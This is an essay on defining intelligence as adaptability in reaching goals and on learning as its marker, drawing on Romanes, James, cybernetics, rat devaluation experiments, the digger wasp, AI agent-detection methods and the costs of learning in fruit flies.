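# Intelligence as adaptability in achieving goals, and the ability to learn as its marker

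## The claim and the terms it uses

Some accounts in psychology, philosophy and computer science treat intelligence as adaptability, meaning the degree to which a creature can still reach its goals when circumstances change. Their proponents often add that the ability to learn is the best sign of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists, many of which relate intelligence to success at some goal and to how well an agent adapts to different surroundings. Defining intelligence as adaptability appeals to people who study animals because they can apply the same definition to a crow, an octopus and a child without asking about language or schooling.

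The account contains three claims. The first is that being intelligent means reaching one's goals when circumstances change, so doing well only while they stay the same does not count. The second is that creatures have this ability to different degrees, so an observer can rank them by it. The third is that intelligent creatures can be identified by their ability to learn.

A person need not accept all three. A creature born with a suitable response to every change it would meet would reach its goals without learning anything. Two animals might each beat the other on half of the problems anyone sets them. Both would then be intelligent to some degree, but their results would not show which is more intelligent. An animal can also learn things that serve none of its goals.

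### From Romanes to McCarthy

The claim about learning has the clearest starting point, George Romanes's *Animal Intelligence* (1882). Romanes wanted to describe the mental level of each group of animals, so he needed a way to tell whether a simple animal had a mind at all. He could observe only what the animal did, and purposeful-looking movement was not enough, since a man with a severed spinal cord will pull his feet away from a tickle he cannot feel. Romanes therefore asked whether the organism learns "to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones" in line with its own experience. A hungry dog that eats a piece of meat may be acting on reflex. A dog that has learned over several lessons to wait for a spoken signal before eating gives the same kind of evidence of a mind as a man does. Romanes reasoned that heredity cannot have provided in advance for changes to its own machinery during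 one animal's lifetime. Critics have discussed at length whether he was right.

Strictly, this is a test for mind. But in the same book Romanes defines "reason or intelligence" as the faculty that intentionally adapts means to ends, in circumstances that may be new to both the individual and its species, which is close to the claim about success. He kept the word "intelligence" for the lower degrees of this faculty, as when an oyster profits by experience. He also ranked animals in ascending order, though he warned that classifying them by mental powers would produce a very different tree from the anatomist's. For example, an ant needs far more psychological study than a beetle, but no more anatomical study.

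Others soon used the learning test. Yerkes, in *Animal Psychology and Criteria of the Psychic* (1905), reported that the physiologist Jacques Loeb took the ability to profit by experience as the criterion of associative memory, and associative memory as the criterion of consciousness. C. Lloyd Morgan, in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), had no doubt that animals apply past experience to new situations, but he considered it an open question whether any of them reason in some stronger sense.

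Psychologists who studied people reached similar definitions while trying to sort schoolchildren and justify their tests. In a 1905 text excerpted as *Binet's Intelligence Test*, Alfred Binet called judgment the fundamental faculty and described it as, among other things, "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". William Stern, who introduced the intelligence quotient in 1912, spoke of "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life", which added the requirement that the circumstances be new.

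In the symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), S. S. Colvin called Stern's formula a little narrow because it stressed problems. But he thought adaptability to the environment was too broad a definition, because it included the instincts of ants, bees and wasps. He instead equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, including by blind trial and error. He concluded that a vocabulary or arithmetic test shows what a child has learned, but shows how well the child learns only if all the children had the same opportunity to learn. Rudolf Pintner, in the same symposium, stayed closer to Stern, defining intelligence as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations, which he attributed to ease in breaking old habits and forming new ones.

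The best-known version from computer science mentions neither novelty nor learning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition that Legg and Hutter reprint. The word "computational" presumably excludes muscle and claws, which also help an animal to get what it wants. McCarthy added that intelligence occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. The differences in kind make ranking difficult, because comparing different kinds of intelligence requires a common measure.

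Definitions of intelligence as adaptation still have support. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites a 2018 survey in which Monett and Lewis asked experts about nine definitions. The computer scientist Pei Wang's did best, with 56 per cent agreeing or strongly agreeing that intelligence is a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. Chen explains that Wang uses "adaptation" to mean effort more than outcome. A system can make the best possible use of what it has and still fail, so Wang's definition differs on this point from the claim about success.

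### Four features of intelligent behaviour

Most of these definitions combine several ideas. In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) identifies four that recur across the sciences and builds a working description from them. On this description, a system is intelligent if it often enough shows behaviour that is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive.

Behaviour is general when it is appropriate in many different tasks and circumstances, whether or not it has to change. It is flexible when it changes appropriately in response to changed, new or uncertain circumstances. It is goal-directed when it suits goals that the system plausibly has. A goal here is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about by varying its means when obstacles arise. William James turned this idea into a criterion of mind. Coelho Mollo calls behaviour adaptive when it changes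 appropriately in light of past interactions with the world.

Adaptivity is roughly the same as learning, which is a lasting change in an individual's behaviour or dispositions that results from its own experience. Learning is slightly broader, since a creature can learn something that does it no good. Fixed behaviour is a response, simple or complex, that the individual's experience does not alter.

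Everyday cases pull the four features apart, at least roughly:

- A pocket calculator has a modest generality. It is as good for a restaurant bill as for a recipe or a tax return, yet it goes about every sum in the same way, pursues nothing, and is no different after a thousand sums.
- A street lamp with a light sensor has flexibility of a sort. It comes on at dusk, in a storm at noon, and in an eclipse that its installer never thought of. But it has one task, it does not learn, and if the bulb fails it has no other way of lighting the street.
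- A fly at a half-open window shows a goal with little else. It heads for the daylight, strikes the pane and tries again slightly to one side, without ever backing off and going round through the gap.
- A person who moves next to a railway line stops waking when the night train passes. This is learning, and useful, but the change concerns one noise and serves no goal that the sleeper is pursuing, and it makes no allowance for the night when the noise means danger.

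The separation is incomplete, since even the fly must vary its path a little for us to have much reason to credit it with a goal. Coelho Mollo takes the four features to form a cluster in which each helps to define the others. He considers goal-directedness the most primitive of them, but none more central than the rest. He notes that the philosopher Ellen Fridland instead treats adaptive learning as the crucial feature and uses it to explain the other three. Her position is a strong, recent version of the claim about learning.

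Coelho Mollo treats the four features as symptoms of intelligence and insists that he is not giving a definition. He leaves "often enough" deliberately vague and includes it mainly to exclude luck. The lack of a definition matters for his answer to a well-known objection. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that finds a sensible response to every possible input by searching an enormous table. It would behave just as a person does, but Block thought it plainly unintelligent. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule such a machine out, and that a working description only has to fit real systems and realistic future ones. That is a fair defence of a research tool, but it doesn't answer Block's question of what intelligence is.

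### Species, origin and the neighbouring concepts

The list of features leaves out brains, human skills and evolution, and Coelho Mollo has reasons for each omission. Using language, chess or formal logic as the standard would set the limits of intelligence by one species' abilities, needs and surroundings, without any argument for doing so. People who study animals or machines would also share no concept of intelligence with people who study humans. They would either miss forms of intelligence that come from very different bodies and minds, or describe them only against a standard that has little to do with what those creatures need.

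The argument for neutrality about origin is similar. A concept of intelligence based on living things would exclude designed systems in advance or understate any intelligence they had, and would lead us to overlook any form of intelligence that only they could have. Different mechanisms may also produce the same abilities, so Coelho Mollo describes intelligence by behaviour alone. Another advantage is that behaviour is easy to observe, though he admits it is harder to classify.

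Such a permissive description risks covering everything, so Coelho Mollo distinguishes intelligence from cognition and rationality. Cognition is broader. It includes perception, memory and simple associative learning, as well as rigid routines and innate biases that experience never changes. Some accounts extend it to bacteria and plants, because they identify cognition with the processes by which living things maintain themselves. Rationality is narrower. Philosophers and psychologists usually use the term for forming beliefs through reasoning, while economists and evolutionary biologists use it for behaviour that is close to optimal in some model. Coelho Mollo counts Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat champions at chess and Go, as rational within their own small domains but not as intelligent, because they lack generality.

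The distinction between intelligence and cognition affects the claim that intelligence comes in degrees. Coelho Mollo rejects the "liberal" view that, because generality and flexibility come in degrees, nearly every organism has a little intelligence and a few have a lot. He argues that calling a bacterium slightly intelligent adds almost nothing to calling it cognitive, and that a scientific term should have some explanatory use of its own. He prefers a vague threshold, with degrees of intelligence only above it, and treats whether plants or bacteria cross it as an experimental question. His argument is about which terms are useful, and he nearly concedes this when he says that a liberal who adds enough distinctions at the lower end of the scale ends up with little more than a different terminology.

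### Three meanings of "adaptation"

The word "adaptation" in these definitions can mean a change in a lineage, a change in an individual during its lifetime, or a good fit between a creature and its habitat.

Evolutionary adaptation is change in a lineage through selection over generations. Romanes gives the example of the jellyfish *Sarsia*, which swims into a beam of light, follows the beam when it moves, and eats the small crustaceans that gather there. He attributed this shrewd-looking habit to natural selection, which had built a reflex that brings the animal to its prey. His dog, which waited for the signal to eat, had adapted by learning. Being well suited to a habitat is a condition that either process can produce. For example, selection has suited the cactus to the desert, and an old street cat may suit its street partly because of what it has learned there.

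An individual can also adapt within its lifetime without learning, as when the skin on a labourer's hands thickens. In *A New Factor in Evolution*, James Mark Baldwin (1896) sorted an individual's modifications by whether their causes were mechanical, nervous or intelligent. He listed imitation, pleasure and pain, and reasoning among the intelligent causes.

Confusing these senses of adaptation makes the account look weaker than it is. Chen objects that adaptation is far too broad a standard, since bacteria adapt, tardigrades (microscopic animals) withstand freezing and high pressure, and birds migrate partly by genetic programme. Chen concludes that successful adaptation is a result of intelligence and cannot define it. But the tardigrade's hardiness is an example of evolutionary adaptation and of fit, so a definition based on goals and changed means need not count it as intelligence. Chen's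 jumping spiders are a stronger counterexample because they vary their hunting movements to suit their prey, which is a change in behaviour within one lifetime and in pursuit of a goal. If these spiders have little or no intelligence, which Chen reports is the usual opinion, then the claim about success must either require more flexibility or be supplemented by the claim about learning.

Chen also points out that "adapting" means something different when applied to machines. For an organism, it means gaining an advantage in survival or reproduction. For an artificial system, researchers often mean that it copes with a wider range of cases, as when a face-recognition program trained in Japan also works in Kenya. If the program did not change between the two countries, it has shown generality.

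### Evidence of intelligence, or part of it

The claim that learning marks intelligence is also ambiguous. It could mean that learning is an evidential marker, so that a creature that learns is more likely to be intelligent, as a person with a fever is more likely to have an infection. It could also mean that learning is a constitutive marker, so that being able to learn is part of being intelligent, as having three sides is part of being a triangle.

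Colvin held the constitutive view outright, whereas Romanes treated his own test as evidence. He took learning as the best available sign of a mind, but allowed that an animal that does not learn may still have a mind it does not show. Some invented figures show that this position is coherent. Suppose that half of all species have minds, that 30 per cent of those show learning when tested, and that 1 per cent of mindless species also appear to learn. The probability that a species has a mind is then about 97 per cent if it passes the test (0.15 out of 0.155) and about 41 per cent if it fails (0.35 out of 0.845), not far below the initial 50 per cent. Passing is strong evidence here because so few mindless species appear to learn. If 30 per cent of them did, the probability after a pass would still be 50 per cent.

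The two readings are open to different objections. A single clear case of a creature that is intelligent but cannot learn, even an imaginary one, would refute the constitutive claim. It would not refute the evidential claim, which concerns how often learning and intelligence go together. To refute that claim, a critic has to show that learning is about as common among unintelligent creatures as among intelligent ones, and no thought experiment can show that. Even a perfect correlation across every animal on Earth would not establish the constitutive claim, because learning might simply be the means by which animals come to behave intelligently. Legg and Hutter give learning roughly this role, valuing it for the success it makes possible.

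Romanes mixed the two readings. In his test for mind, he treated learning as evidence, but he made experience part of the definition of reason when he wrote that reason is always subsequent to individual experience. By that definition, an animal that solved a new problem at first sight using only inherited abilities would not have reasoned.

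## Having a goal and varying the means to it

Defining intelligence as reaching one's goals in changed circumstances requires a way to tell which things have goals. In his textbook *The Principles of Psychology*, finished in 1890, James (1918) looked for one by comparing living creatures with lifeless things that seem to want something.

### A fixed end and a varying path

Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also takes the straightest line to Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Air bubbles in a pail of water rise until they meet an upturned jar and stay there, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog that needs air also swims straight up, but when the jar stops it, it explores until it finds its way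 down and under the rim.

The filings and the bubbles follow a fixed path and reach the magnet or the open air only if nothing blocks it, while the lover and the frog can keep changing their path to reach the same end. James based his criterion of mentality on this difference. A creature shows a mind when it pursues future ends and chooses means to attain them. He also thought that in an intelligent agent the idea of the end, before the end exists, helps to cause the behaviour. An observer can see the frog get out from under the jar, but can't see whether an idea of air helped cause its escape.

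One of the two claims can hold without the other in frogs that have lost most of their nervous system. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is then amputated, the frog will often use its left foot instead. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as evidence of purpose in the spinal cord. They reasoned that a trigger that fires the right barrel of a shotgun does not switch to the left barrel when the right one is empty. The physiologist Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could still escape from under a glass bell, much as the intact frog escapes from the jar.

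James reported these arguments without endorsing them, and his fuller description of the headless frog gives some reason for doubt. With only its spinal cord working, the frog lies flat, does not breathe or swallow, and stays on its back if turned over. Its wiping movements vary so little that he compares them to those of a jumping-jack, a toy whose legs twitch when its string is pulled. After the amputation, the frog first moves the stump to no effect. Many frogs then pause, "as if for deliberation", before raising the other foot. A fixed rule to wipe with the nearer foot, and then with the other if the irritation continues, would produce the same sequence.

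So even very simple systems can meet the criterion if it is judged by behaviour alone. James saw this difficulty. Tears that wash a cinder out of the eye serve their purpose as well as running to catch a train does, and an observer might be unable to tell which of the two the person willed. Romanes's test would have excluded the frog's spinal cord unless it learned something.

### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

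Later writers tried to define having a goal without mentioning ideas. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow did so in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the system stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They had in mind negative feedback, in which the system registers how far it is from the final condition and acts to reduce the difference, as a torpedo does when it steers towards its target.

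Feedback also explains some failures to reach a goal. A patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth may correct each error by too much, so that his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

A thermostat fits this account, but it has only one means to vary, the length of time the heater runs. It switches the heater on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough, whether the weather, an open window or both changed the temperature. Whether the goal is the thermostat's own or its owner's is a separate question. If the heater breaks, the thermostat can't light a fire or shut a window, so it does little better than the bubbles under the jar.

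Three other accounts describe the range of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal, without specifying the mechanism. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), considered cases in which an action and the circumstances it has to match both depend on an earlier event. For example, a goalkeeper's dive and the flight of the ball both depend on the kick. The dive is directed at a save if the keeper would have dived to match the ball's flight in each of a range of directions. R. B. Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), treated a system's behaviour as more plastic the more varied the conditions under which it would still reach its goal. Ernest Nagel, who developed his version in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and later lectures, also stressed persistence, meaning that the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise carry it away from its goal.

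Plasticity and persistence seem too broad as criteria for having a goal, because even a ball in a bowl meets them. It rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released, and rolls back after a push. Nagel therefore also required that the quantities that compensate for each other be independent, meaning that any value of one could occur at a given moment with any value of the other. A room's temperature and its heater's output are independent, since a rewired heater could be on in a hot room, and it takes a thermostat to coordinate them. The ball's distance from the bottom and the force pulling it back are not independent, because the laws of mechanics fix one given the other.

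This works only if we describe the ball by its position and the force on it. If we describe it by position and velocity, the two are independent, since a ball can pass any point at any speed, and it still ends up at the bottom. An obstacle is a simpler test. The ball returns to the bottom after a push, but if we glue a ridge across the side of the bowl, a ball released above the ridge can come to rest behind it, without reaching the bottom by another route.

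Israel Scheffler raised a harder problem in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). If having a purpose means standing in a feedback relation to an object, then a cat waiting at an empty mouse hole has no purpose, because there is no mouse for its behaviour to be related to. Plasticity accounts for the cat fairly well, since the cat would have caught a mouse in many other circumstances. It can't account for an alchemist searching for the philosopher's stone. No such stone is possible, so there are no conditions under which he would find it, yet he is plainly looking for something and may be very inventive about it.

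A satisfactory account must therefore let a system have a goal and fail to reach it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to build failure into the definition. They require that a goal-directed action begin in relation to a goal, and that the creature compensate for disturbances or switch strategies along the way. The action must also end in a way that makes sense in relation to the goal, whether the creature recognises success and moves on, persists because it has not yet succeeded, or gives up. The alchemist can meet these conditions, but the ball can't, because it merely stops. But to explain why the alchemist is searching for the stone in particular, it is natural to suppose that some idea of the stone guides him. Animals can't report their ideas, so testing the same supposition about them requires an experiment.

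### Making the goal worthless

Psychologists tested whether an animal acts to reach a goal by changing the value of the goal and leaving the path to it clear. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may have learned that pressing produces food, and press because it wants the food. Or the food may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat presses whatever the consequences. Both explanations predict that a trained rat will press, but they differ on what it will do if the food becomes repulsive while the rat is away from the lever.

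Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then taught one group to avoid the food it had worked for by pairing that food with illness from an injection of lithium chloride. A control group learned to avoid the free food instead. All the rats could then press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to avoid the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

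The argument depends on the lever being empty. If pressing had still delivered the tainted food, the rats might have stopped because each press now had a nasty consequence. With no food delivered, they could press less only by combining two things they had learned separately: that the lever gives this food and that this food makes them ill. The control group rules out the possibility that illness alone had made the rats sluggish. In a later test, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

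In a second study, in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Some rats earned food with 100 presses before the food lost its value, and others with 500. The rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less, as before, but those with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had kept its value. With practice, the rats had apparently stopped pressing for the sake of the food and started pressing because the lever was there.

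Researchers on animal learning now routinely separate goal-directed actions from habits. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, animals perform goal-directed actions to get closer to a goal that they represent in memory. Habits may also lead to the goal, but animals perform them more automatically and without the goal in mind. The same test works on people. Valentin, Dickinson and O'Doherty (2007) let volunteers drink their fill of one soft drink. The volunteers then pressed the button for that drink less often but kept pressing the button for another. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) found that long training made adults, too, less sensitive to a reward's loss of value.

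Long training does not always have this effect. Colwill and Rescorla reported in the 1980s that rats that could choose between responses earning different foods remained sensitive to the value of each food after extensive training. To find out why, Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) gave two groups of rats similar amounts of both foods, but gave just one group a separate lever for each. Only the rats with two levers kept taking the food's value into account. Having to choose seems to keep the consequences of an action relevant.

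A single animal's action can also be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Even lightly trained rats did not stop pressing the lever altogether when the food had lost its value, and Dickinson later explained that he and Adams had suspected the remaining presses were habits. So whether a rat pressing a lever has a goal may be the wrong question.

The experiment tests whether an animal's behaviour depends on the value of its goal, which obstacles do not test. If someone tied its right paw, a rat with a strong habit might well press with its left, doing what the headless frog did, and so vary its means to a goal it no longer valued. If the rat presses less when the goal becomes worthless, we have much better evidence that a representation of the goal guides its behaviour. We still learn little about how resourceful the rat is, because it may know exactly why it is pressing the lever but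 know no other way to get food.

### The digger wasp and her cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* provides the best-known example of behaviour that looks purposeful but supposedly turns out to be mechanical. The female stings a cricket to paralyse it, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, as if to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. In the usual version of the story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. She repeats this each time the experimenter moves the cricket, forty times in one account, without ever pulling it straight in.

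The engineer Dean Wooldridge told this story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made it widely known. Part of its appeal is that we readily judge animals this way. Calvo, Martin and Symons point out in *The Emergence of Systematicity in Minimally Cognitive Agents* that we think less of a honeybee when it bounces against a window pane, or of a dog when it chases its tail, because the animal does not adapt to its failures.

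But when Fred Keijzer traced the story's history in *The Sphex Story* (2013), he found that the results had been equivocal from the start. The forty repetitions come from the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who also described wasps from another colony that behaved differently. After he had moved the cricket two or three times, they dragged it straight into the burrow. Later studies did not settle the matter. People who retold the story left out the exceptions and kept using it as proof that insect behavior is rigid.

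Keijzer's finding shows only that this anecdote is poor evidence that digger wasps aren't clever. Even the version with forty repetitions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the wasp finds the cricket wherever the experimenter has put it and brings it back to the same place each time. This is a modest example of varying the means to a fixed goal, though she does repeat a step she has already completed. An animal may be flexible at one step in a sequence and rigid at the next, so an experimenter who interferes at only one step learns only about that step.

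### Describing a system by its goal

Dennett held that something has goals if the intentional stance is a good way to predict it. Taking this stance means treating a system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its supposed beliefs and desires make sensible. He contrasted this with the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets his view as implying, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is goal-directed. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) is less subjective than that, since it holds that the patterns in behaviour are real and that an observer who misses them loses predictive power.

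Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned Dennett's idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system as a "device" by stating what output follows each input, and as an "agent" by stating a goal and assuming that the system acts more or less optimally to reach it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because assuming that it has the goal of reaching the ground still leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The move-choosing network in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board. Its mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes only a few words to state.

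Orseau and colleagues start with even odds on the two types of description and update by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The probability that the system is an agent is then:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons, with some rate of error. In the device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. The table scores each description by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path. A lower score is better, and each difference of 1 between two descriptions multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring one by about 2.7.

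| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 92 per cent to 8 |

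For the straight path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The roundabout path also counts as an agent's, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to another. Describing it as an agent with a single goal scored 92.14, while describing it as a device scored 64.49 (lower is better). When the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal, their score fell to 30.30.

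Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which descriptions the observer has available. The wall-following triangle might be trying to avoid walls, but all four goals on the list involved balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative. They tested it only in small gridworlds, as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* points out.

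### What the system would have done

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it isn't trying to. The rock is an awkward example, because "it stays where it is" is a very short device description, so the method might well classify the rock as a device. The objection is stronger for a complicated mechanism that does the best possible thing by accident.

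Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does next from what it has observed. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does meet the definition, since it would choose another price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

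Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

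- Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So the mouse should go right. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right with probability only 0.1. The two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays as it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. If both change at once, it should go right again. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would behave exactly like the real one in the original set-up, and get the cheese just as often, but it would not adapt to any of these changes.

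The same method can show what the mouse's goal is. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to arrive wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this sort correctly identifies agents and their goals, but they assume, among other things, that every agent responds to every change in the best possible way, which real mice don't do.

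A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of most artificial systems trained by reward, which would act differently only after retraining. By this reasoning, Romanes's jellyfish, which inherits its habit of swimming into the light, might owe its apparent goal to natural selection as the thermostat owes its goal to a designer.

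The definition is also stricter than obstacle tests about what counts as adapting. The headless frog that wipes with its left foot after losing the right may have been following one policy all along, whose second step it normally doesn't need. To count as an agent, it would have to change the policy, for example by starting to use the left foot first.

Whether a system passes the test then depends on how it finds out that the world has changed. A person can be told. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the mouse could find out over repeated trials, in which case it passes by learning. The rats with 500 rewarded presses did not adapt when the food lost its value, but they never had the chance to press the lever and receive the food that now made them ill. After enough of those trials they might have stopped pressing, and an observer who allowed them the trials would then have called them agents.

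## When learning pays and when fixed behaviour does better

An animal that discovers a change by trial and error, as the well-practised rats would have had to, makes mistakes that an animal born with the right response avoids. Learning is therefore worth having only when its benefits outweigh the harm from those mistakes.

### The price of learning

Mery's thesis on fruit flies, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), describes several disadvantages of learning. An inexperienced animal wastes time and makes mistakes. Bumblebees need practice before they can handle a new kind of flower efficiently, and some young birds die because they are not yet good at finding food. Learning also takes energy, because the animal has to collect, process and store information. An animal that is able to learn has to build and feed the nervous tissue for it even if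 it never learns anything, and the energy and protein this takes can't go into eggs, growth or its immune system.

Some ways of coping with change take fewer resources than learning. Natural selection can give a lineage a fixed response, or a fixed rule for choosing between responses based on a signal, much as a street lamp comes on when the light fades. An animal with such a rule inherits both the signal it responds to and the response, whereas a learner can change either one. The rule therefore works only if the animal faces changes similar to those its ancestors faced.

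### A model with two actions

Suppose that an animal can do A or B on each of T occasions in its life, and that one of these actions earns a unit of food and the other earns nothing. In a share p of lifetimes A is the right action throughout, and in the rest it is B. A learner guesses for the first k trials, is right half the time, and then always chooses correctly. It also pays c units for its nervous tissue. On average, the two kinds of animal earn:

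- Always does A: pT
- Learns: T − k/2 − c

Suppose a life has 100 trials, and each correct action gains 1 unit. A learner that guesses for the first 10 trials loses 5 units on average to wrong actions, and its learning tissue uses another 5, so it gains 90 whichever action is right. If p is the proportion of lifetimes in which A is right, an animal that always does A gains more than the learner when p is above 0.9, and one that always does B gains more when p is below 0.1. The learner does best when p is between 0.1 and 0.9.

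The length of life also matters. With 20 trials and the same losses from learning, the learner earns 10 units. An animal that always does whichever action is more often right will earn at least that much, so learning never does better. With 1,000 trials, the learner earns 990, and always doing A is better only if A is right in more than 99 per cent of lifetimes.

If the right action switches during a life, and the learner notices each switch at once and starts guessing again, it loses k/2 units in every stretch between switches. In a life of 100 trials, it earns 70 units if the right action switches every 20 trials, but only 45 if it switches every 10, because it then spends its whole life guessing. An animal that always does A earns 50 if A is right half the time. A learner that needs five mistakes to notice each switch earns no more than that, even when switches come only every 20 trials.

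### Change between generations and within a life

The biologist David Stephens refined the common view among biologists that learning is useful in a changing environment. In his 1991 model, its usefulness depends on when the change happens. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises his conclusion that learning has an evolutionary advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. Selection can supply a fixed response if the right action stays the same for many generations. If the right action changes too often within a life, an animal's experience is out of date before the animal can use it.

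Dunlap and Stephens (2009) observed in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that biologists had "few hard facts about how learning evolves". They experimented on fruit flies, varying how reliable experience was and how often the best action changed. To see why both should matter, suppose that an inherited preference is right in 70 per cent of generations. If a fly's early experience points to the right choice 90 per cent of the time, the fly should follow that experience. If experience is right only 60 per cent of the time, the fly should keep to its inherited preference, even if learning takes no effort.

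The flies evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of environmental change and reliability of experience. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009, thesis) reports that the interaction between the two determined whether learning evolved. So to tell whether a habitat's inhabitants should learn, we need to know how reliable their experience is as well as how changeable the habitat is.

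### Breeding flies that learn

Mery and his supervisor, Tadeusz Kawecki, had already shown that fruit flies can evolve to learn better, and that this has drawbacks. They kept eight experimental populations and eight control populations. In each generation, they let 150 adults from each population lay eggs in the dark for three periods of three hours, with a choice between a dish of orange jelly and a dish of pineapple jelly. For the experimental flies, one of the dishes in the first period also contained bitter quinine. Neither dish contained quinine in the other two periods, but the experimenters bred the next generation only from 250 eggs laid in the third period on the fruit that had not been bitter in the first.

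A fly therefore left more descendants if it still avoided the fruit that had tasted bitter several hours earlier. The bitter fruit alternated from one generation to the next, so an inherited taste for orange would have helped one generation and harmed the next. On Stephens's account, this pattern should favour learning. A fly could also leave more descendants by laying more eggs on both fruits. Mery considered this an advantage over breeding from the best learners, because learning would evolve only if its benefit outweighed any reduction it caused in the number of eggs laid.

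From about generation 15, the experimental flies markedly avoided the fruit that had been bitter hours before. They also did better than before with unfamiliar flavours. In tests, they learned faster and remembered for longer. Flies laid under 2 per cent of their eggs on the bitter dish from the start, and this figure did not change, so they had not become better at detecting quinine.

The larvae of these flies competed less well than control larvae, although they had not yet learned anything about where to lay eggs. Mery interprets this as a disadvantage of simply having the ability to learn. In another experiment, some flies faced a learning task every day while others lived under similar conditions with nothing to learn. The flies that had to keep learning laid significantly fewer eggs, and their ability to learn also declined.

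The price varies from species to species, and researchers have not always found one:

- Parasitoid wasps from lines selected for fast learning lived as long as control wasps and laid as many eggs, according to *What are the costs of learning?*. The only sign of a cost was that their descendants gradually lost the ability once the experimenters stopped selecting for it.
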